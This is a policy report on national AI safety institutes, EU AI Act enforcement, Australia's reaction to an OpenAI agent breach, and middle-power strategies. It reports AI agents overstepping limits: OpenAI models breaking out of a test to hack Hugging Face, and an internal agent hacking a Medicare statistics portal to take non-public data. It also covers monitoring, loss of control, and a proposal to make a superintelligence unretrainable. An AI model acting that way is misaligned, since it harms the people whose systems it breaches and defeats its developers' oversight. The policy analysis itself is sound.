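In February AISI expected to open another funding round that summer, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who changed subject for a one-off grant may return to their old subject when the money runs out.

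### Institutes in other countries

At least seven other governments or blocs have set up similar bodies. Their budgets are hard to compare because some governments announced a sum for several years, some fund a host organisation and others publish no separate figure. Most of the figures below come from an institute's first year or two, so some are probably out of date.

| Body | Set up | Money | Staff |
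|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 2023 | about £66M a year in 2025; £120M in the 2026 Budget | over 100 technical |
| US CAISI | 2024 | $10M for 2024 | not known |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | €46.5M to start | 140 planned, about 50 of them on safety in 2025 |
| Japan | 2024 | not known | about 30 in 2025 |
| South Korea | 2024 | not known | 30 planned for 2025 |
| Singapore | 2024 | S$50M for the host research centre, from 2022 | not known |
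| Canada | 2024 | C$50M over five years | not known |
| India | 2025 | about ₹205M for safe AI within a national programme | spread across partner institutions |

Even on old figures, AISI is by far the best funded of the national institutes. Canada's C$10 million a year is about a twelfth of AISI's £66 million. The EU AI Office has more staff in total, but it is a regulator with legal powers over developers, and many of them do other work.

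CAISI, the US counterpart, receives less government funding than the UK AI Security Institute, but it has an advantage that more funding could not give the UK institute. It is part of a government that can stop an American company from releasing a model, so developers have a strong reason to cooperate even when the tests are nominally voluntary.

### The institutes' network

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The founders included Kenya, which had no institute, but not China or India. The members compare methods and run joint exercises. In one exercise, with results published in July 2025, they tested how well AI agents avoid leaking sensitive information, committing fraud and being used for cyberattacks.

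In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Beaumont presents the new name as a commitment to rigorous evidence. It also drops the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had removed from their own names earlier that year. The omission probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. The members have since published points of agreement and open questions about testing, and met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice.

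The network is more useful for helping countries learn how to test models than for enforcement, since it cannot demand access to a model or make anyone act on a result. AISI's testing software, Inspect, is free and used by governments, companies and academics, so a new institute can start without writing its own. AISI has also signed agreements with Germany and with Australia's institute. Sharing methods may be the least expensive way for Britain to influence other governments, because the people who design the tests largely decide which dangers those governments look for.

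### How far the influence goes

AISI is good value for Britain because it costs much less than training a frontier model and gives the government people who can tell ministers what new systems can do. When a developer repairs a safeguard after an AISI test, users everywhere benefit, so the spillover *k* in the first section's model is positive here.

However, Washington could withdraw Britain's access, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed. The companies also control what outsiders may publish. Liam Byrne, who chairs a parliamentary committee, told Burnham in November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an unnamed evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A developer that disagrees with AISI's findings can also release the model anyway.

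The model would also be hard to repeat in many countries. Companies accept tests by the UK and US governments partly because both employ people the companies respect, and they are unlikely to give 20 governments early access. A smaller country would probably gain more by sending researchers to AISI, or by testing what others neglect, such as how safeguards work in its own languages. AISI also doesn't need much money from philanthropists. A donation of £1 million would add less than 1% to its latest award, but could pay for most of a small institute elsewhere.

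### Guardrails through the G20

Britain is now trying to turn AISI's expertise into international rules. It takes over the presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, for 2027. In September Burnham promised to put AI high on the agenda, arguing that governments, not technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about it (Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

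Burnham went further on 30 November, after AISI's directors warned him. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it, though they called this highly uncertain. They also said, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

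Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
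- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Of the guardrails, the third would affect AISI the most. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the companies, which would require developers to give outsiders access instead of leaving it voluntary.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the presidency to seek guardrails against loss of control, but warns that Britain needs the United States and China on board. That will be hard to achieve. China could endorse the first guardrail without changing much, but letting foreign experts inspect Moonshot or DeepSeek would be a far bigger concession. The United States may resist too, since American companies would have the most to disclose.

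Britain could achieve more modest goals with fewer countries. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should lead them. In March, Chatham House (2026) had recommended that governments set up back-channels for AI emergencies, like the Cold War's "red phones", and get developers to share more information about failures. Middle powers could set up the channels among themselves, but they would still depend on developers for the information about failures.

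AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency. American officials' willingness to discuss independent checks on developers is a better sign of the compact's chances than their agreement that humans should stay in control.

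## European and Australian attempts to regulate foreign developers

AISI tests American models because their developers allow it, whereas the European Union relies on law. No EU company competes with the leading American and Chinese developers (Mistral AI in Paris comes closest), but about 450 million people live in the EU, and foreign companies must follow EU rules to sell to them. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes rules for general-purpose models that bind any company offering one in the EU, wherever its headquarters are (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

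Most of the EU AI Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, are the ones that apply to developers of frontier systems. EU lawmakers added these rules late in the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT appeared.

### Which models the rules cover

The European Commission, the EU's executive, generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, images or video. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do large-scale harm. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

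The American diffusion rule controlled model weights only above 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that and probably covers every leading American model and the best Chinese ones. Developers who publish a model's parameters are exempt from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The rules have applied since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until August 2027 to make models released before that date comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cut-off, so almost every model near today's frontier had to comply from release. DeepSeek's R1, released before the cut-off, still has some months left to comply.

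The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This matters because companies often use their strongest models internally for months before selling them.

### What developers have to do

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them for systemic risks, assess and reduce those risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against hackers and physical theft.

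The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), requires every signatory to examine four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These dangers include both misuse and misalignment.

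Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report describing the model, the risks the company looked for and the safeguards it added, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The company must also protect unreleased parameters from theft by intruders or its own staff. It must tell the AI Office within two days of learning that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

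Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must meet their duties whether or not they sign. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a developer who does not sign must show compliance by other means. Developers who sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty.

The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one that takes in €30 billion a year could be fined up to €900 million. Refusing to answer a request for information is a separate offence.

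### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Several of the others, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are unlikely to train a model near the systemic-risk threshold, so the safety chapter matters to only a few signatories.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety chapter and has to satisfy the transparency and copyright rules in some other way. Meta refused altogether. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

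No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have the same duties as OpenAI if they offer their models in the EU, but the AI Office will have less information about them and fewer ways to put pressure on them. It could order a website to stop offering Kimi K3, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded. This limits the law's value against misuse, since the models that criminals can run without supervision come mostly from companies that did not sign.

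### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can demand documents, make a developer hand over a model for testing, and restrict or recall a model.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in these dealings, infers from the letters that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than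 30 companies received the letters but dates them to 1 September. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, given his work. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI Regulation Enters the 'Substantive Enforcement' Phase") (高, 2026). OpenAI might have told the office privately, but if so, Benifei evidently had not heard.

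On 11 September Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, said that it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU Threatens AI Providers with Model Recall"), notes that the Commission had never before mentioned a recall in connection with actual incidents. By early December the Commission appeared to have issued no fines under these powers and recalled no models.

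Too few staff may be one reason for the slow start. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The rest of the Act is further behind schedule. A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement. Neither delay directly affects the powers over general-purpose models, which belong to the Commission.

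The United States has directed most of its pressure at the EU's other digital laws. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December the Commission fined Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, and the US government then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. A month later the Commission opened another investigation into X, over sexual images that people had made with its chatbot Grok. So the threats did not stop the Commission from acting against a well-connected American company, though €120 million is a small fine for such a company.

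### The Brussels effect

The Brussels effect is the tendency of companies or other governments to adopt EU rules outside the EU. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung analysed it in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), when the AI Act was still a draft. They described a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules elsewhere because offering one product is cheaper than offering two, and a de jure effect, in which other governments pass similar laws. They thought both were likely for parts of the Act, and expected large American firms selling high-risk systems to change their practices most.

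Whether companies extend a rule worldwide depends largely on the cost of keeping a separate European version. A notice telling users they are talking to a machine is easy to show only to Europeans, but limiting a change in training to Europe would mean training a second model, which would cost far too much. Most of the safety chapter's duties would be similarly expensive to meet only in Europe. If a developer retrains a model or protects its parameters better to satisfy the AI Office, users in Nairobi benefit as much as users in Berlin.

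In 2021 and 2022, around the time of Siegmann and Anderljung's analysis, members of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether people in AI safety should move to Brussels to work for the EU. Supporters pointed to the Brussels effect and argued that Europeans were unlikely to get jobs in the American government. Sceptics replied that the EU had no leading AI developer and might matter little if transformative AI arrived soon.

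Supporters were right that the law would bind frontier developers and that people from their field could help to write it. Anderljung became one of the nine chairs and vice-chairs named for the safety chapter. But the high-risk rules, which Siegmann and Anderljung had expected to spread most readily outside Europe, do not yet apply even there. The sceptics were right that the process would be slow. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and could not fine a developer of general-purpose models until 64 months later. If transformative AI arrives within three years, there would not be time to repeat that process from the beginning, though people could still help to enforce the Act.

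The evidence on company practice is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act had passed, so the Code may have done more to entrench existing practices than to create new ones. Some companies have also kept products out of Europe instead of changing them everywhere. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU the versions of its Llama models that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. In September 2026 the Commission would not say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU. OpenAI's agents hacked other organisations' computers a year after the company signed the Code.

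Other governments have copied parts of the EU's law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes extra duties on high-impact uses and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative, as the EU does. But its maximum fine is about $20,000, a negligible sum for a frontier developer. Australia's plans, described below, resemble the European safety chapter more closely, though an incident prompted them and ministers might have chosen similar duties without a European example.

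### Leicht's objections

Anton Leicht's criticism, from early 2026, is more about politics than drafting. He concedes that the safety chapter is an effective way to put the Act's duties into practice, but he expects the Commission to back down as soon as a rule becomes a real burden, because a developer can then complain to the White House and use its own economic weight. He also thinks that regulating foreign companies by setting conditions on their access to consumers works best the first time, while officials can settle the details quietly, as happened with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. In his view, AI now gets far too much attention from presidents and voters for anyone to do this again.

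The postponement of the high-risk rules supports his prediction to some extent, though European companies also wanted the delay. The events since August neither confirm nor refute it, because answering a questionnaire is not much of a burden. An order to delay or withdraw a leading American model would be a better test. If companies fix problems to avoid such an order, it might never come, and outsiders would then struggle to tell whether the regulator had deterred companies or was afraid to act.

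He also objects that California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, already provides much of the same transparency. He doubts that the difference was worth the effort spent in Brussels. The laws overlap, but they give officials very different powers.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | Australia's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | models above 10^25 operations | models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500M a year | frontier developers |
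| At release | confidential report to the AI Office | public report | not yet settled |
| Incident reports | within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | "rapid" |
| Official testing | AI Office can demand access | none | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Maximum penalty | €15M or 3% of turnover | $1M per violation | "significant" |
| Status in December 2026 | enforceable since August | in force since January | legislation due in 2027 |

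A $1 million fine is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions, and California cannot order a developer to hand over a model or change it. SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it probably would not have covered the Australian breach. However, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, whereas the EU's research exemption makes it arguable whether its rules cover such models. State law is also vulnerable, because Trump ordered federal lawyers in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws and Congress could override them entirely. If state laws were struck down or overridden, the European duties would be the main binding ones left on American frontier developers.

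Leicht's remaining objection is that European regulation discredits safety advocates in Washington. He adds that publicly describing national laws as a way to constrain the United States has made treaties harder to get. These claims are difficult to test. On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill for a permanent AI safety board with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Both are Democrats, so the bill is little evidence of whether the European example has put Republicans off. The agent incidents that summer probably influenced its timing more than anything that happened in Brussels.

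The strongest reply to Leicht is that the effort he questions has already been made. Companies now file reports under binding duties, and a European engineer who joins the evaluation unit adds almost 3% to its staff. Joining could be a good use of a career even for someone who agrees with him that the campaign for the Act was a mistake. His advice to build defences at home instead is a stronger argument against campaigning for another such law than against joining the unit.

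### The Medicare breach

Australia had no law of this kind, and its attempt began with an incident. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute. It then hacked a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and took public and non-public data. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November.

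| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent hacks the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute know | 92 |

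OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It sent its warning to an address for public reports of security flaws. The company told the agency it had found no sign that the model had read patients' records or deleted anything. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

The Australian government ordered a rapid review and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations, but kept the findings secret. The third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that ministers consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour". The government also announced a new regulator. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*,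 frontier developers would have to secure their models during development and use, let outsiders evaluate them, publish their safety frameworks and report incidents promptly.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI sent its email 29 days after it recorded the breach, and under the European Code it would probably have had five days. But the 54 days before that passed because OpenAI had not noticed the breach, or at least had not recorded it. To shorten that period, a regulator would have to make companies monitor their agents as they run. Monitoring would also do more against misalignment than a deadline, because a company could stop an agent before it reached a second website.

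### What power Canberra has over a foreign company

Australia's computer-crime laws already cover acts committed abroad that have effects in Australia. The larger obstacle to prosecution is that these offences generally require a person who meant to break in or knew what was happening, and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that several Australian experts wanted the company prosecuted. When journalists asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese gave no direct answer.

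The review suggests a "failure to prevent" offence to fill this gap. A company would commit a crime if its model caused harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it, whether or not anyone there intended the harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Prosecutors would still have to prove what reasonable steps are for a technology that its developers cannot reliably control, and they would need OpenAI's records to do so.

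Australia could collect a fine from a company with Australian customers, staff or property. Its ultimate threat, to shut a company out of the market, is weaker than the EU's because Australia has about 28 million people, a sixteenth of the EU's population. A developer might leave if Australian rules were expensive and unlike those elsewhere. It would have much less reason to leave over duties it already performs for the EU's AI Office, since the same tests and much of the same paperwork would do for both regulators. European law could help other countries most by reducing this extra work, so Australian officials have a good reason to copy its definitions and deadlines closely.

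Companies also want Australian data centres, which need land, electricity and public consent. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the breach increased scrutiny of data centre approvals. Ministers could attach safety conditions to those approvals without waiting for the 2027 legislation. But Australia depends on the United States for its defence, so Leicht's worry about American retaliation applies there too.

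Embarrassment had some effect before any of this happened. In early October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee and described new measures to control the company's agents (White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The Medicare breach was news around the world, and Australia is a rich American ally. A smaller or poorer country might have received only the email.

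Whether the duties cover cases like the portal hack will depend largely on how ministers define them. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that they will apply to AI companies "when operating in Australia". The agent that hacked the portal was not a product anyone in Australia had bought, and a company could argue that its internal research abroad is not covered. It could make the same argument under the EU's exemption for research. Australia's Parliament could rule out this argument by making any company that sells AI in Australia responsible for the harm its models do there, including models it has never released.

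Staffing will also be difficult. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test frontier models and investigate incidents. The AI Safety Institute is supposed to do the testing, but it will compete with the UK, the EU and the developers for the same few specialists.

Australia was responsible for part of the delay. Services Australia took a day and a half to notice the warning, and the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The Australian government can fix this without foreign permission by setting up a monitored address for AI developers and keeping an official on call.

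## Proposals for middle powers to act on their own

The EU and Australia try to influence foreign developers by setting conditions on access to their markets. Others think middle powers need a stronger or different approach, and four of their plans are detailed enough to compare. Researchers at ControlAI, a campaign group, and Conjecture, an AI company, want middle powers to stop the United States and China from building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every kind of thinking. Leicht wants middle powers to stop trying to steer the superpowers and prepare for whatever AI brings. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI, wants them to offer the United States help against China in return for guarantees. Three analysts at the Carnegie Endowment want each government to choose a strategy that suits how AI develops.

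No government has adopted any of these plans, so the best evidence about them is what middle powers control in the chip industry and how the US government has treated allies that disagreed with it.

### The Vassal's Wager

ControlAI and Conjecture start from a forecast, *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, which assumes that AI takes over most AI research. The country with the best systems would then improve them fastest, and its lead would grow until it could defeat every other country. The forecast describes three possible outcomes of the race: one superpower reaches that position, people lose control of the AI, or a superpower that sees it is losing attacks the leader's AI programme and starts a major war.

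A middle power has little chance of winning such a race and can't stop it alone. It could ally with one superpower, a strategy the forecasters call the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war, and then respects an ally that can no longer help or hurt it. If the chances of these four steps were 60%, 70%, 80% and 80% (invented numbers, each assuming the earlier steps went well), the wager would succeed about 27% of the time.

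The forecast depends heavily on leads growing, and the American lead over China has not grown so far. The forecasters find the future much harder to predict if progress levels off before then.

### An agreement without the superpowers

To escape the wager, ControlAI and Conjecture propose a binding agreement that neither superpower has to accept at first:

1. Members commit themselves to a system of limits and inspections that would prevent superintelligence if enough countries adopted it.
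2. The agreement takes effect once its members have at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population.
3. Members control exports of AI hardware and software, and restrict imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement.
4. The agreement sets red lines for dangerous research and fixes a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
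5. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right of self-defence.

Members would act together at every step, so that retaliation would fall on all of them. As the coalition grew, the disadvantages of staying outside would grow too. Eventually, either superpower could badly weaken its rival by joining, and the last country outside would be isolated.

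The GDP condition is easy to meet in theory, since the EU and the UK together produce about a fifth of the world's output. The population condition is much harder to meet, because the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have only about 9% of the world's people. They would also need India, which has nearly 18%, or a group of countries such as Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Mexico, whose governments have so far shown little interest in halting AI.

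Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have the same aim but start with the superpowers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. In their draft treaty, the United States and China lead the coalition and are the first members of its executive council. They reason that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, another developer would reach the frontier, probably within a couple of years.

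The treaty would ban any new training run above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. The ban's threshold is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, and the ban would have covered DeepSeek's R1. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because developers could otherwise keep improving models without more chips. MIRI's *Summary* says that countries could respond to violations with sanctions and, if those failed, with narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

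ControlAI and Conjecture would use the same kind of verification as Scher and colleagues, so the two proposals could fit together. A group of middle powers could start the agreement, and the superpowers could take it over later. Scher and colleagues think a coalition with both superpowers could bring in nearly everyone else, which is plausible. ControlAI and Conjecture's plan is harder, because countries with 20% of the world economy would have to influence those with the other 80%.

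Neither superpower wants such a treaty today, as Scher and colleagues admit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine when that might change. A moratorium serves a superpower's interest once the expected harm from losing control exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy. The range of conditions where this holds currently looks limited but may be growing. Sanctions from middle powers would reduce the benefit of supremacy, while better evidence of danger would raise the expected harm from losing control. The evidence is probably easier to provide, and it doesn't require threatening an ally.

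### Leicht's case for working at home

Leicht admires the ControlAI and Conjecture paper for honestly spelling out what stopping the superpowers would take, but he thinks it also shows why the attempt would fail. Middle powers would have to threaten the digital infrastructure of the United States, with no way to back down, and any of them could gain by leaving. If the plan became well known, he expects it would offend Americans and make safety advocates look disloyal at home.

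He wants advocates in middle powers to work instead on resilience to misuse, economic security and national AI strategy. His approach to resilience relies on the fact that American officials who worry about misuse can try to regulate the models, while European officials mostly can't and would have to pay for defences. European countries are rearming, and he sees their defence budgets as a natural source of money for technology that protects against AI-assisted attacks.

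Leicht argues for economic security and better strategy partly to reduce the risk of war. If some countries get powerful AI before their neighbours, one may attack because it thinks its advantage won't last, and the conflict could disrupt supply chains or affect relations between Washington and Beijing. Desperate middle powers might also use their position in the chip industry to halt AI development, which he considers economically suicidal. He therefore counts good advice to middle powers as safety work even when it makes them less interested in regulating AI.

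He is right that advocates have limited staff and credibility, though he has no measurements of how much credibility they have lost through European campaigns. His claim that outsiders can't affect American development is too strong. AISI's tests led Anthropic and OpenAI to change their safeguards, even though neither company was legally required to cooperate. But AISI worked quietly with technical staff, which fits his view that foreign influence works best when politicians aren't paying attention.

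Leicht's advice on economic strategy has changed more than his advice on safety. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, he recommends finding a bottleneck, a sector that AI needs before it can have effects in the real world, and building economic and foreign policy around it. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. More recently, he has proposed that allied democracies build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, according to the interview summary *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*.

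That would be $125 billion a year, roughly 0.6% of the combined GDP of the G7 countries other than the United States. It is less than a fifth of the $700 billion that Brookings expects five American companies to spend on capital projects in 2026. So the coalition might build a good model but would have trouble keeping up with the leaders. It would also add a competitor to the race that ControlAI and Conjecture want to stop. Leicht doesn't accept this as an objection to European model development and has criticised safety advocates for raising it.

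The economist Cristina Caffarra criticizes him from the other direction. He has also proposed combining European industry with American frontier models, and Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, expects this to leave Europe more dependent on the companies that make those models.

### Forethought's bargain with Washington

Forethought expects American companies to build superintelligence first, but thinks the outcome is uncertain enough that the United States needs its allies' help to beat China. It suggests that countries such as the UK, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan support the United States in return for access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces.

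Access to AI alone might keep middle powers prosperous. AI needs factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands to produce anything of value, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies also compete on price, much of the gain will go to the owners of those inputs. But this argument is much weaker if one company's systems can replace the workers and design better factories.

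Forethought suggests that middle powers could secure access to AI partly through commercial means. They could host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, buy shares in AI companies, or use so much AI that the companies would lose a lot of money by cutting them off. The companies would then have their own reasons to resist an order like the one that shut out foreigners in June 2026.

The plan also includes threats. Allies would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States if Washington refused them access. Later, when leaders understand what is at stake, allies would ask for kill switches that let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise. Forethought admits that selling to China instead is far outside what politicians currently discuss, but the idea has begun to appear in Dutch debate. Boekestijn (2026),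 in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* ("Europe Must Try to Force Reciprocity from the US"), argues that Europe should withhold machines made by the Dutch company ASML if it can't get advanced American models, and talk to China if that fails.

The second stage of Forethought's proposal is a backup in case the United States gets so far ahead that it no longer needs other countries. Allies would first demand a pause. If Washington refused, they would demand that superintelligence be trained to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. This would bind the United States only if its government could not retrain the system, switch it off or replace it. That means permanently handing power to an AI, which most people worried about misalignment would consider a disaster. Inspectors would also have to judge whether Americans could defeat the AI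 if they tried, which is much harder than checking how a company trained it.

Middle powers can already fall back on Chinese open-weight models, which trail the frontier by months, without making any bargain with Beijing. This strengthens the position of US allies because Washington can do them less harm by withholding access. It also leaves China with less to offer them in exchange for chips, at least while Chinese companies keep publishing their best models.

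### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and his two Carnegie co-authors don't assume that superintelligence is coming. Their four scenarios combine slow or fast progress with a small or large frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and the cheap ones.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

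Chokepoint World is closest to what Forethought expects. In this scenario, one company or a small group builds systems that others can't copy, partly because developers have learned to block distillation. The US government can then ration access and has an incentive to do so, especially for models that are useful for hacking or war, as it briefly did in June 2026. A middle power therefore needs to have something the United States can't easily do without.

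When the premium is small, a middle power has much less to fear from Washington because it can use a cheap model that is nearly as good. Adopting AI quickly probably matters more in that case, particularly if progress is fast and slower economies fall behind within a few years. If the premium is large and progress is slow, governments have more time to negotiate over who gets which systems.

Evidence in late 2026 points to fast progress and a lead of several months, which falls somewhere between the Transform or Die and Chokepoint World scenarios. The American crackdown on distillation and rented chips could widen the lead. The Carnegie analysts note that the speed of progress and the size of the lead are connected, since relying on ever more computing power could produce both rapid progress and a bigger lead.

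One proposal is for middle powers to build leverage at chokepoints in the supply chain, on the grounds that it is valuable in almost every scenario and most valuable in the most dangerous ones. The proposal cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s, which is a good example but took decades to pay off. A government that has no chokepoint today probably can't create one before 2030, so the advice mainly helps countries that already have one.

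### Who controls which step

Several countries control steps in making AI chips that other countries can't quickly replace. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* gives countries' shares of chip design, chipmaking equipment and advanced manufacturing. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* breaks down the tools for deposition, which lays thin films on a silicon wafer.

| Step | Who controls it |
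|---|---|
| Chip designs and design software | United States, about 85% |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits | Netherlands: ASML is the only supplier |
| Chipmaking equipment as a whole | United States 45%, China 2%, other countries 53% |
| Most deposition tools | United States: 75% to 100%, depending on the tool |
| Tube-based deposition and diffusion tools | Japan, 84% |
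| Manufacturing of the most advanced chips | Taiwan: TSMC makes about 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | South Korea has a leading position |

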